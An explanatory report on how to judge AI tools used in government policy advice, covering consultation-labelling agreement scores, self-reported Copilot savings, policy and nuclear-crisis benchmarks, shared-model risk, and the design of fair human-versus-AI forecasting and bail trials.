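Consultation replies often have no single correct classification. Two reviewers may disagree on whether a complaint about an untrained beautician concerns safety or qualifications, so the rate at which human reviewers agree with each other is a sensible baseline for an AI tool.

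Consult, the UK government's tool, proposes a list of themes. Officials revise the list, and an LLM then labels each reply with the themes it mentions. On the water review, Consult had F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82 against two groups of reviewers, who scored 0.74 against each other. The largest test, Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), used a consultation on disability benefits and employment support, with 125 reviewers and 87,738 replies to individual questions. Consult scored 0.816 against a reviewer, while two reviewers scored 0.710 against each other.

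The benefits test favoured Consult because reviewers saw its labels and changed those they disagreed with. This may partly explain why Consult seems at least as good as a person in these results.

Suppose Consult labels a reply "cost" and "safety". Two reviewers accept both labels, but one adds "training" and the other adds "age limits". Each reviewer has an F1 of 0.80 with Consult but only 0.67 with the other reviewer. Consult appears closer to the reviewers than they are to each other, but only because they both started from its labels. The same would happen with any tool if reviewers kept most of its labels and made different changes to the rest.

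Reviewers may also accept a label they wouldn't have chosen themselves. The median reviewer in the benefits test spent 19 seconds on a reply. The two scores also came from different stages of the test. Pairs of reviewers checked the first 17,000 replies, policy experts then gave more feedback on the themes, and single reviewers checked the other 70,738. If the feedback made the themes clearer, it would have raised Consult's score but not the score between reviewers.

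The water review's scores are stronger evidence if its reviewers labelled the replies before seeing Consult's answers. The government's announcement doesn't state whether they did.

#### A blind test

The Department for Transport worked with the Alan Turing Institute to build a tool that labels consultation replies using Google's Gemini models. In the more informative test in its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), people and the AI labelled the same replies to 11 questions without seeing each other's labels, and the F1 score was 0.75. On seven questions from live consultations, where researchers corrected the AI's labels, the score was 0.93.

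Reviewers seeing the AI's labels first may explain much of this gap, but probably not all of it, because the two tests used different questions and different reviewers. The lower figure is the better estimate of how often the AI and a person would independently agree. On some questions, the Department for Transport also compared people with one another, and the AI generally agreed with people at least as much as they agreed with one another. This supports the claim that AI can label replies about as well as people.

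The AI was less reliable at deciding what the themes should be. In the blind test, it found 124 of the 165 themes that people had found, and half of its themes matched none of theirs. Some of the unmatched themes may have been real points that people had missed, and others may have been errors. Mistakes at this stage carry over to the labelling, since the tool can't label replies with a theme it has missed. The department cites a study in which LLMs had to find the themes and then label the replies, and the best F1 was only 0.45. Officials who use the department's tool therefore read a random sample of replies and correct the list of themes before the AI begins labelling.

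#### The 83% figure

The UK government also announced that Consult agreed with at least one of the two groups of reviewers on the water review almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison unfairly favours Consult, because it could match either group, while each group could match only the other.

If "agreed" means that they gave a reply exactly the same themes, we can make a fairer comparison by working out Consult's average agreement with a single group. Consult can match both groups only on the 55% of replies where the groups agree, and at most one on the other 45%. To match at least one group on 83% of replies, it must have matched both on between 38% and 55%. Its average agreement with a single group was therefore between (83 + 38)/2 and (83 + 55)/2, or 60.5% to 69%. This is still higher than the 55% agreement between the groups, but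 by much less than the announcement suggests.

#### Can a good score hide a wrong conclusion?

A minister is likely to ask which concerns came up most often, and a high F1 score doesn't guarantee the right answer. For example, Consult scored 0.76 in the test on Scotland's consultation about cosmetic procedures. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) report in *Consult Evaluation* that differences between Consult and the reviewers had minimal effects on how the themes ranked. On average, a theme moved by about one place or less. But on the question they use as an illustration, Consult and the reviewers disagreed about which theme was most common.

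| Theme | Replies, according to Consult | Replies, after reviewers' corrections |
|---|---|---|
| A | 318 | 250 |
| B | 277 | 329 |

Reviewers removed theme A from 84 replies and added it to only 16, so Consult was repeatedly applying it where it did not belong. This kind of error is more harmful than random disagreement. When several people label thousands of replies, many of their different mistakes cancel out in the totals, but a single tool that misapplies a theme will miscount it throughout the consultation.

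In the Scottish test, Consult also rarely flagged replies that raised something new. It used the label "other" 47 times, while reviewers used it 793 times. Some of the reviewers' 793 uses were mistakes or marked general expressions of disapproval. Reviewers later found most of the missing points in a longer list of themes that Consult had condensed into its proposed list.

Consult's human baseline also varies between tests. Makinson and colleagues mention an earlier test in which two reviewers scored 0.81 against each other, compared with 0.74 on the water review and 0.710 on the benefits consultation. A tool that scores 0.76 would look worse than people in the earlier test and better in the other two. The difficulty of the replies and the clarity of the themes affect both human and AI scores, so an agency needs to measure agreement between people on the same replies it uses to test the AI.

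#### Which replies did the AI read?

The claim that Consult analysed more than 50,000 responses to the water review also needs context. The Independent Water Commission (2025) received 50,114 responses, but 48,345 (96%) came through four campaigns. It used Consult to help find themes in answers that followed its questionnaire, while its policy experts read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and environmental groups themselves.

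Dividing the work between Consult and experts was sensible. Consult took about two hours and cost £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results. But the agreement scores apply to answers to set questions, so they don't show how well Consult would have summarised a regulator's long technical submission.

After the Scottish test, the UK government announced that it would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials checking every reply. The evidence supports doing this for labelling replies if officials check a sample for each common theme. A few themes caused most of the corrections, and a sample drawn from the whole consultation could easily miss a problem with one of them. Officials should also keep control of the list of themes, because the evidence for using AI there is weaker.

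### When users estimate their own savings

Many figures for the benefits of AI in government come from users' own estimates. For example, the UK government gave 20,000 staff Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant built into Office software, in a trial that relied on their own estimates of the time saved. The government said Copilot could save officials two weeks a year.

Australia ran a similar trial from January to June 2024, with more than 5,765 Copilot licences. The country's Digital Transformation Agency explains that agencies nominated the participants, who may therefore have been more enthusiastic than their colleagues. Global Government Forum's *Australian government workers save an hour a day* (2024) reports that 69% of users said Copilot made them faster, 61% said it improved their work, and 86% wanted to keep it.

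The Colorado trial shows why such answers can mislead. All eight officials said the AI tool was useful and that they would use it at least sometimes, and half thought it saved time, but the software recorded an average saving of only four seconds. The officials also thought more highly of the tool's quality than reviewers did in blind comparisons. Magesh and colleagues cite a similar result from software engineering, where programmers with AI help wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure.

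People may misjudge how much time AI saves them because they notice how quickly a draft appears but forget the time they spend correcting it. They also have to guess how long the task would have taken without AI. Even with an accurate estimate, a ministry wouldn't know whether officials used the saved time to improve their advice.

But a tool can pay for itself even if it saves little time. The Australian Treasury, which ran its own 14-week trial with 218 staff in 2024, calculated that Copilot would cover its cost if it saved a mid-level official about 13 minutes a week, according to Information Age's *Treasury releases Microsoft Copilot trial results*. An hour a day is 300 minutes a week, so Copilot would be worth buying even if users had overestimated their savings twentyfold. Self-reports are therefore reasonable evidence for buying a cheap office tool, as long as it doesn't make the work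 worse, but poor evidence that AI gives better advice than officials do.

The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative AI (Copilot) in The Treasury* found that almost two-thirds of users considered the tool suitable for basic administrative tasks, but that its value for complex work was limited, partly because of privacy and security restrictions. Staff also used it less than expected. An average across all tasks would hide the difference between basic and complex work, which matters because policy advice is mostly complex.

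Usage figures are even weaker evidence. Redbox, an assistant that the UK government built to summarise documents and draft briefing notes, had 5,330 users at its peak. This suggests that officials found it convenient, but not that ministers received better briefings. The government stopped developing it after technology companies began to offer similar tools, often as part of software deals that departments already had.

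### How far did anyone follow the advice?

The trials differ in what they measured and in how far they followed the AI's work.

| Trial | Time | Quality | Last thing measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Bank of Ireland | Reported by participants | Blind grading | Answers to set questions |
| Colorado | Recorded by software | Blind comparison | Draft questions for claimants and employers |
| UK evidence review | Recorded by the two researchers | Judged by the research team and the departments | The finished review |
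| Consult | Checking time recorded by software | Agreement with reviewers | Labels and ranking of themes |
| Copilot in Australia | Estimated by users | Users' opinions | Users' experience |
| Sri Lanka, under way | Not a listed outcome | Use of evidence | Policy documents |

None of the trials tested whether AI help with the advice led to better policy. Even in Colorado, the researchers used past claims, so they couldn't tell whether better questions would have led to more accurate benefits decisions.

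The UK government says the AI tool Consult helped speed up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales. A faster decision is a benefit if the decision is right. But nobody prepared the same advice without Consult to see whether the Independent Water Commission would have recommended something else, and it will take years to learn whether the new system works better than Ofwat.

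Measuring how advice affects outcomes is difficult, partly because better advice may change few decisions. Suppose AI changes the recommendation in 10 out of 100 decisions, and the new option turns out better in six cases and worse in four. The net gain is two more successful policies. If about half of policies succeed anyway, two groups of 100 decisions could easily differ by seven successes through luck alone. A ministry would need thousands of comparable decisions to detect the improvement, and few ministries make that many.

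## Judging advice when no outcome can settle it

Even thousands of decisions with known results would leave some disagreements about advice unsettled. Suppose a city can afford either to shelter 100 homeless people for the winter or to give 30 of them permanent homes. Two advisers accept both figures, but one recommends the shelter and the other the homes. The homes are the better choice if each is worth more than about 3.3 winter shelter places (100/30), and no later event can show whether a home is worth that much.

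Foreign policy advice is even harder to judge. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, point out that a government may pursue security, legitimacy, economic advantage and its own political survival at once, while other states hide what they want. They call defining success "partly a political act". They suggest splitting evaluation into smaller tasks that researchers can test, and having people combine the results. That would help to check the figures of 100 and 30, but someone would still have to choose between the plans.

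Researchers who want to score the choice itself, without an outcome to judge it by, have compared an AI's recommendations with experts' choices, asked experts to rate the recommendations, or compared AI models with one another.

### Agreement with experts

*What Would an LLM Do?* (Le Coz, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested LLMs on dilemmas facing non-profits that work on homelessness in Barcelona, Johannesburg, Macau and South Bend, Indiana. Each scenario had four options. GPT-4.1, one of the models tested, wrote nearly all the scenarios, and researchers and local experts reviewed them.

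Two experts from each city except Macau ranked the options in ten scenarios about their own city. The researchers told them there was no single correct answer. The table shows how often the two experts' first choices matched, and how often GPT-4.1's first choice matched an expert's, averaged over the two.

| City | Expert and expert | GPT-4.1 and expert | Highest possible score for GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
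| Barcelona | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Johannesburg | 50% | 55% | 75% |
| South Bend | 20% | 50% | 60% |

The last column is calculated from the first. When two experts disagree, an adviser can match only one of them, so if they agree on a share *a* of the scenarios, an adviser's average agreement with the two can't exceed (1 + *a*)/2. In South Bend, GPT-4.1 came close to that limit. The experts there agreed slightly less often than the 25% expected if they had picked at random.

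GPT-4.1 therefore agreed with the experts at least as often as they agreed with each other, as the UK's Consult tool did when labelling consultation replies. But with only ten scenarios per city, one changed answer moves the experts' agreement by 10 percentage points. The result also depends on the measure. When Le Coz and colleagues compared full rankings of the four options, Johannesburg's experts were closer to each other (a correlation of 0.50) than to GPT-4.1 (0.28).

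On ten further scenarios set in no particular city, GPT-4.1's answers matched those of one expert from South Bend 60% of the time, one from Barcelona 40% and one from Johannesburg 20%. The model may have more information about American debates on homelessness, or the South Bend expert may just have had priorities similar to those in its answers, but three experts are too few to tell.

None of these figures measures correctness. GPT-4.1 and an expert could both choose a policy that would fail, and two experts could disagree without either giving bad advice. An agreement rate also doesn't show how the choices differed. Experts often chose policies that would give people more control over their lives or a place in the community, whereas GPT-4.1 leaned towards immediate physical safety. For people living in their vehicles in South Bend, an expert chose grants to help them move into stable rooms,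 while GPT-4.1 chose a monitored parking lot. A city that relied on GPT-4.1 might get advice that leans the same way every time.

Le Coz and colleagues also ran three of the disputed Barcelona choices through a computer simulation, in which GPT-4.1's policies met homeless people's needs slightly better overall than the expert's. But another LLM determined how each policy would change the simulated people's behaviour, so the result may show only that two LLMs produce similar judgements about which policies work.

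Advice can also be judged against officials' past decisions. *Street-Level AI* (2025) compared LLMs' rankings of homeless people with official scoring systems and with caseworkers' decisions about who got help, and found that the models reproduced neither. This is a problem for an agency that wants its existing priorities applied consistently, but a model that matched the caseworkers perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes.

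A low agreement rate means little if the people in the comparison aren't experts, because a model that disagrees with them might still agree with experienced diplomats. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), Solopova, Skorik and colleagues compared six recent models with groups of graduate students in four simulated crises, including one over Greenland. The models made the same choice as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. The paper notes that agreement measures similarity, not the quality of the strategy.

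### Experts' ratings

Experts can also rate a recommendation directly, which lets an AI score well with an idea that nobody else had. In *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (2026), Edwards, Edwards and colleagues introduce PubRec-Bench, a set of almost 500 recommendations from 110 British and American reports on care homes, children's services and serious incidents involving children. They gave LLMs the evidence behind each recommendation and asked them to write their own. Five experts with government policymaking experience then rated 240 recommendations by GPT-4o.

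When GPT-4o had no example to follow, its recommendations averaged about 2.8 out of 3 for relevance to the evidence and 2.5 for similarity to the human-written ones. Experts considered about 60% of GPT-4o's recommendations practical enough to act on.

The human reference here was the original recommendation, which the experts could see. But Edwards and colleagues report no ratings for the originals, so we can't tell whether 60% is better or worse than people achieve. A recommendation that matches the original could still be poor, because Edwards and colleagues say that people who write such recommendations very often produce poor ones. The raters also agreed relatively little with each other, so a good average may hide disagreement about what makes a recommendation good.

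LLMs would be cheaper raters than experts, but they aren't a safe replacement. Two of the three LLMs that Edwards and colleagues tried gave higher scores to their own recommendations. None of the automatic measures, including the LLMs' ratings, correlated above 0.5 with the experts' ratings.

A blind comparison with human advice supplies the missing baseline. In *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025), three experts ranked recommendations presented in random order, some written by LLMs and others by the researchers who had conducted studies on Chinese social security. This method can show which advice experts prefer but not which would work, and experts who share a mistaken belief will prefer advice that repeats it.

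Advice can also be rated against a fixed standard, with no human baseline. The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), which advises on conflict resolution, scored six AI systems' advice on real conflicts in Mexico, Sudan and Syria. IFIT's *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026) reports that the average score rose from 26.7 out of 100 in 2025 to 37.1 in 2026. ChatGPT scored highest, at 47, below the pass mark of 50. IFIT concludes that people can't rely on these systems as independent advisers. That may be right, but the announcement gives no score for a human mediator, so it doesn't show whether a local peacemaker would get better advice from one.

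### Comparing models with one another

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, worked with the company Scale AI on a test that has neither a human reference nor a pass mark. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, gave seven LLMs from 2024 a set of 400 scenarios, such as a dispute over a border treaty, with two or three options for each. Swapping the countries involved produced 66,473 questions.

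In CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose force about 17% of the time when the only options were to escalate or not, while a small Llama model did so about 45% of the time. The models tended to recommend more forceful action to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia. Differences between models were statistically significant for escalation but not for intervention, cooperation or alliances.

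A foreign ministry can learn from this that changing its AI model might change the advice it gets, but it can't learn which model gives better advice. Force may be the right choice in some of the scenarios, and there may be good reasons to advise two countries differently. Jensen and colleagues do not claim to know the right answers, and they suggest that future research put the same scenarios to human experts.

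The same team's next test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), also lacks a human reference, because experts on nuclear policy disagree so starkly that a fair reference would need many experts. The team put each question to eight newer models five times. On crisis questions, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. On average, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of these questions, and on 24% it recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others.

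Researchers can measure consistency without knowing the right answer, so it is a useful test for this kind of advice. An adviser whose recommendation depends on when the minister happens to ask isn't reliable. But consistent advice can still be bad. Gemini was the most consistent model on the crisis questions, and it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

Multiple-choice tests can also exclude the best advice. When Jensen and colleagues let the models reject all the options on a sample of questions, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. In all 14, they proposed cooperating on certain conditions, as a human adviser might well have done.

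### Different models, different priorities

Two models can also interpret a policy's purpose differently before they recommend anything. The Tech Policy Press analysis, which found that Grok missed the safety provisions in an export rule, covered many more documents. The researchers had commercial LLMs judge how far each policy concerned national security, safety, civil and human rights, competition law and economic resilience. Grok typically put more than 70% of the weight on one of these, and in over a third of cases more than 80%. ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely to recognise that a policy had several goals, while the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi behaved more like Grok.

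The pattern appeared in 91 model policies and again in 883 other documents, so it is unlikely to be random variation. Updates to the models could still change it. The human reference was a set of scoring rules that experts helped develop. A minister can't weigh a goal that her briefing leaves out, although some policies do have one main purpose, so finding more goals isn't always better.

Models differ politically as well. Frazier and Reddie (2026), in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, cite tests by the *Washington Post* in which only two leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, appeared to give ideologically neutral answers to policy questions most of the time. ChatGPT-5.5 gave left-leaning answers to the vast majority of the questions.

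Frazier and Reddie want the US Congress to create a Commission on Public AI Use, which would compare models' reasoning with the public's. For each area of government, such as policing, a committee would write secret test cases and assemble the facts and arguments. A panel of citizens, drawn by lot to mirror the relevant population, would decide each case and give its reasons. The models would receive the same material, and the committee would score how closely their decisions and reasons resembled the panel's. When buying models, agencies would give a significant preference to those that scored highest.

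Frazier and Reddie admit that this method rewards a model for agreeing with the panel, not for giving good advice. If the panel is wrong, a model that reasons better loses points, and companies may train their models to imitate the public. The public has no single view on issues such as abortion and immigration, so Frazier and Reddie would test whether a model presents each side fairly. On technical subjects such as bank regulation, the panel's view would depend heavily on how the committee presented the facts.

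These problems make the score a poor basis for choosing a supplier, but it could still be useful. If a model consistently gives more weight to cost than citizens do, a minister should know that before she reads its advice. She may still side with the model, perhaps because the law requires it or she has information the panel lacked. She also has her own priorities, which voters may have elected her to pursue. Advice that sets out what would be lost under each option may therefore help her more than a recommendation that follows average opinion.

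### When every department makes the same mistake

A model's bias or error matters more if every department uses that model. Pozniak and Sania warn that ministries and allied governments with the same suppliers could all fail at once.

An invented example shows why average accuracy can't reveal this risk. Ten departments must each decide whether to prepare for a fuel shortage. The table compares three sources of advice, each wrong 10% of the time.

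| | Officials who err independently | Officials who share an assumption | One AI for all ten departments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of departments with wrong advice | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that none has wrong advice | 35% | 55% | 90% |
| Chance that at least five do | 0.2% | 5% | 10% |
| Chance that all ten do | 1 in 10 billion | 5% | 10% |

In the middle column, the shared assumption fails 5% of the time and misleads everyone. The rest of the time, each official has about a 5.3% chance of making a separate mistake. The last column assumes that the AI gives every department the same answer.

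If one or two departments are unprepared, the others can lend them fuel, but they can't if all ten are unprepared. The single AI is the most likely to result in no mistakes, but also the most likely to leave government without reserves. Even an AI that was wrong only 5% of the time would mislead all ten departments far more often than independent officials would.

A shared system can cause harm without a rare disaster. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove that when several decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can become worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate for each one alone. They mainly consider how job and loan applicants are screened, so the result may not apply to ministries that make unrelated decisions.

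One reply is that human agencies share assumptions too. Officials from across the United States overestimated what savings incentives would do, and both public and private forecasters failed to predict recessions. The middle column is therefore probably more realistic than the first. Compared with officials who share an assumption, the AI doubles the chance that all ten departments are wrong. Halving the AI's error rate would remove that difference.

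The last column may also exaggerate the danger. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the theoretical worry as perfectly correlated errors, but the nuclear test shows that an LLM can answer the same question differently each time. Departments would also phrase their questions differently and supply different documents. This would break up some shared errors, though probably not a consistent leaning such as GPT-4.1's preference for immediate safety. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a quick analogy with single-crop farming doesn't show that shared algorithms are bad. It questions, for instance, whether they make the same people more likely to lose out everywhere.

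Another reply is that a government can use several models. If three models were each wrong 10% of the time and erred independently, at least two would be wrong at the same time only 2.8% of the time. If they always erred together, the figure would still be 10%.

Actual models fall in between. In the homelessness study, most pairs of models made the same first choice 70% to 80% of the time, more often than the experts did, although the models answered many more scenarios. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) reports that systems trained on the same data reliably produce more similar outcomes. Results were mixed for systems built on the same general-purpose model and depended on how developers had adapted it. A ministry that buys from three suppliers may therefore gain little diversity if all three products rely on similar data or the same underlying model.

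Models can agree often without sharing a flaw. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that whether models agree "too much" depends on how often one would expect independent models to agree. For example, many models may get a question wrong simply because it is hard.

A shared error may be easier to correct than many separate ones, as Coglianese and Lai argue, but someone has to notice it first. When officials in two departments reach different conclusions about a fuel shortage, a minister has a reason to ask why. If both departments rely on the same model, they may make the same error, and she may see no disagreement to ask about.

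## How to design a comparison both sides could accept

Suppose an employment department runs training schemes, hiring subsidies and job-search courses. Its officials predict what each programme will achieve, and the department wants to know whether AI would predict better.

As the combined view recommends, the department starts with its minimum requirements and applies them to both officials and AI. Every forecast must cite evidence that a reader can check, every option must be lawful, and a named official must answer for the advice.

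Next, the department writes down a claim that matches what the trial will measure, as Salaudeen and colleagues recommend. Here the claim is that the AI predicts the employment effects of the department's programmes better than its staff do.

### Sealed forecasts on the same questions

The department picks programmes that it is about to evaluate with randomized trials. For each one, forecasters answer two questions:

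- By how many percentage points will the programme raise employment? They give a best estimate and a range that should contain the result 80% of the time.
- How likely is it that the measured gain will be large enough for the programme to pay for itself? This has a yes-or-no answer, so it gives a Brier score.

Officials working alone, AI working alone and officials assisted by AI all answer the same questions. The department adds a simple rule as a baseline, such as predicting the average effect of its past programmes. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of AI systems' judgement in designing experiments, also scores every task against both experts and a deliberately weak baseline.

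Six officials forecast each programme, and a random draw decides which three have the AI's help, so that over the whole trial each official works with it about half the time. No official forecasts the same programme both with and without the AI, because an official who has seen the AI's answer can't forget it. The department also records the forecast in the advice the minister receives, since the clearance process may have changed it.

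An outside body, such as the national audit office, stores all the forecasts with the date and time. Calculating the scores is arithmetic, but someone may have to decide which published figure answers a question, or whether to drop a programme that changed halfway through. The people who make those decisions shouldn't know who made which forecast. If experts also grade the written reasons, the reasons should all be in one format with the names removed.

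The department publishes its rules for interpreting the scores before it sees any. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI's chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to disclose whether they set their thresholds before or after running a test.

### Giving people a fair test

Reports on AI tests often give little detail about the people used for comparison. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks that test AI with questions about images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. Without knowing the time limit, a reader can't tell whether the AI beat careful people or hurried ones.

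*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends giving people and AI the same instructions, response format and tools. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, add that researchers should match the questions given to people and AI, recruit people with the right expertise, pilot the task, and report how much people's scores vary. They also say members of the research team shouldn't be participants. In the department, this would exclude anyone who chose the AI system or wrote the questions.

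Equal conditions can conflict with realistic ones. *TasteVal* gave its experts the same time and computing power as the AI, and paid them to study the subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. That is a good test of what well-prepared experts can do. But the department wants to know what it would gain by changing its current process, so its officials should have their usual deadlines and tools. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, similarly says tests should reflect the conditions of actual use as far as is practical. If the department can afford it, testing a second group of officials with more time would show how much it could gain without AI.

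Officials and the AI also start with different information. Officials may know that a job centre is short of staff, while the AI may know hundreds of foreign studies. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests predictions of scientific experiments, had experts answer each question first from their own knowledge and then with background notes, and tested AI models with and without the same notes. The department could do the same with a file containing the programme's plan, past evaluations and officials' notes on local delivery. If the AI does worse than officials in the first round but matches them in the second, it lacked information rather than judgement. The final comparison should use the second round, because everyone then has the same file.

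Officials also need an incentive to forecast accurately. *ChatBench* (2025) ran one pilot that paid people extra for correct answers to maths questions and one that didn't. Average accuracy was higher with the incentive in 19 of 27 comparisons, though the gains were small. A modest prize for the most accurate forecasters would therefore make the human baseline a little stronger.

Officials who use AI need practice as well. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) suggests that people may do badly with AI in experiments partly because of how researchers run them. People who learn the correct answer after each case can work out when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. Before the trial, officials could practise on twenty past programmes and see the result after each one.

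### How many questions?

Because everyone answers the same questions, the department can subtract one forecaster's score from another's on each question and average the differences. The number of questions it needs is:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / d)²

Here s is the standard deviation of the score differences, and d is the smallest average difference worth detecting. The 1.96 keeps the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d.

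If s is 0.20, detecting a difference of 0.05 in the Brier score takes 126 questions, since (2.8 × 4)² = 125.4. Detecting a difference of 0.02 takes 784, since (2.8 × 10)² = 784. The value of 0.20 is an assumption that a pilot should check. If s turned out to be 0.30, detecting a difference of 0.05 would take 283 questions instead of 126.

A difference of 0.05 is large. In Mandel's reanalysis, analysts improved their forecasts by 0.044 when they updated them after reading an intelligence report. A trial with 126 questions could easily miss an improvement of that size.

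The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but three questions about one programme are not. If a training scheme fails, it will probably disappoint on employment, earnings and benefit claims alike. The department can correct for this by multiplying n by:

1 + (m − 1) × r

In this formula, m is the number of questions per programme and r is the correlation between score differences within a programme. With three questions per programme and a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is 2, so the department needs 252 questions from 84 programmes instead of 126 from 42. The analysis should also account for this grouping. NIST, the US standards agency, recently found that a family of statistical models suited to grouped data often measures uncertainty in LLMs' scores more precisely than current techniques do.

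Few departments run 84 trials in a couple of years. The rest could pool their questions with other departments or regional governments, or accept that they can detect only large differences. A comparison also needs enough officials answering the questions. The International Network says human baselines should themselves be statistically robust, and if the same two people answer all 126 questions, the results mostly reflect how those two perform rather than how officials perform in general.

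The AI and a department's officials may not be equally good even if the comparison finds no significant difference. With 126 questions and s at 0.20, the margin of error is about 0.035 either way. If the AI scores 0.01 worse than officials, the true gap could be anything from 0.025 in the AI's favour to 0.045 against it. The department could then adopt the AI if it had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 0.05 in return for faster forecasts, but not if it had set the limit at 0.02.

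### Randomizing who sees the AI's advice

Better forecasts don't necessarily lead to better decisions, because officials may ignore the AI or follow it in the wrong cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues set out a method for comparing the decisions of people alone, AI alone and people with AI in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (PNAS, September 2025).

The method addresses the problem that a decision can prevent us from learning whether it was right. When a judge releases someone without bail, we can see whether the police arrest that person again, but when the judge demands bail, we can't see what would have happened without it. We therefore don't know how many of a judge's bail demands were needless.

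Ben-Michael and colleagues solve this by randomly choosing the cases in which the judge sees the AI's recommendation. Suppose there are 1,000 cases in each group, with these invented results:

| | Judge alone | Judge with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail, arrested again | 150 | 135 |
| Released without bail, not arrested again | 600 | 585 |
| Bail demanded | 250 | 280 |

With the AI, the judge released 15 fewer people who were later arrested, and also 15 fewer who stayed out of trouble. Because the groups were drawn at random, about the same number of people in each would have stayed out of trouble if released without bail. The judge with the AI must therefore have demanded bail needlessly from about 15 more people. In this example, the AI replaced 15 mistaken releases with about 15 needless bail demands. We still don't know how many of the 250 or 280 bail demands were needless,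 only the difference between the groups.

Whether that is an improvement depends on the cost of each mistake:

Change in cost = change in mistaken releases + c × change in needless bail

The weight c is the harm of one needless bail demand relative to one mistaken release. If c is 1, the AI leaves total harm unchanged (−15 + 15 = 0). Total harm falls if c is 0.5 (−15 + 7.5 = −7.5) and rises if c is 2 (−15 + 30 = 15).

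The method can also assess an AI that decides alone, even though no such AI took part in the trial. Where the AI and the judge agree, there is no difference to measure. Where the judge released someone but the AI would have demanded bail, we can see whether bail was needed. The outcome is unknown only where the judge demanded bail but the AI would have released the person. Researchers can find the range in which the true result lies by calculating it twice, first assuming that all of these people would have stayed out of trouble and then assuming that none would.

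#### What happened in the bail trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this to 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. The algorithm, called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), scores people on their age and criminal history, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The PSA is much simpler than an LLM.

Seeing the PSA's recommendation made the judge 5.6 percentage points more likely to agree with it, but did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong. Ben-Michael and colleagues report in their 2024 preprint that, in the 943 cases the judge decided without the PSA, the judge released 195 people for whom it recommended bail and demanded bail from 89 for whom it recommended release. How the PSA would have done alone is uncertain only in those 89 cases, 9.4% of the total.

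On its own, the PSA would have demanded bail needlessly more often than the judge did. The judge was clearly preferable if a needless bail demand is at least 1.78 times as harmful as a mistaken release. At lower ratios, including equal harm, the data were not enough to tell which was better. The PSA was not clearly preferable at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. Llama 3, an LLM that received the same information about each person, was also harsher than the judge.

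This is only modest evidence against algorithms, because the data were interim, the paper presents the results as an illustration of the method, and one judge held all the hearings. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Greiner said the algorithm seemed to have been set too harshly, and he and co-author Kosuke Imai argued that recalibration could fix this.

The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), measured what happened to the people arrested. It found that the PSA influenced decisions, reducing releases without bail from 58% to 45% among people with the second-highest risk score for new crimes. But 28% of people were accused of new crimes when the PSA was available and 27% when it wasn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

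Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons. The PSA's scores didn't separate risky people from safe ones very well, and bail seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5% of people. If so, even perfect advice about bail would have prevented little crime. Before testing an AI, a department should check that the decision the AI would inform affects the outcome.

### Six ways the comparison could go wrong

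#### Outcomes appear only for adopted policies

The employment department has the same problem as the judge whenever it rejects a proposal. If it funds 60 of 100 local training schemes, it never learns how the other 40 would have done. Randomizing which officials see the AI's advice would show whether the advice improves their choices.

The result for AI alone may be too imprecise to use. Suppose the AI would have funded 20 of the 40 rejected schemes. If all 20 would have worked, the AI made 20 more correct decisions than the officials on these schemes. If none would have worked, it made 20 fewer. The difference between their overall scores could therefore fall anywhere within a range of 40 percentage points.

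The department could narrow the range by funding ten of those 20 schemes, chosen by lottery. If six worked, it could estimate that about 12 of the 20 would have worked. The estimate would be rough, and the department would probably spend money on some schemes that fail, so it should limit the lottery to cheap, lawful schemes on which officials and the AI disagree.

#### Advice changes the outcome it predicts

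A useful warning can score badly because people act on it. Suppose an AI gives each of ten schemes a 70% chance of missing its target. If nobody intervened, seven would miss and the AI's Brier score would be 0.21. But the department responds to the warnings by sending extra staff, so only three miss. The AI's score worsens to 0.37, although its warnings led to four more schemes meeting their targets.

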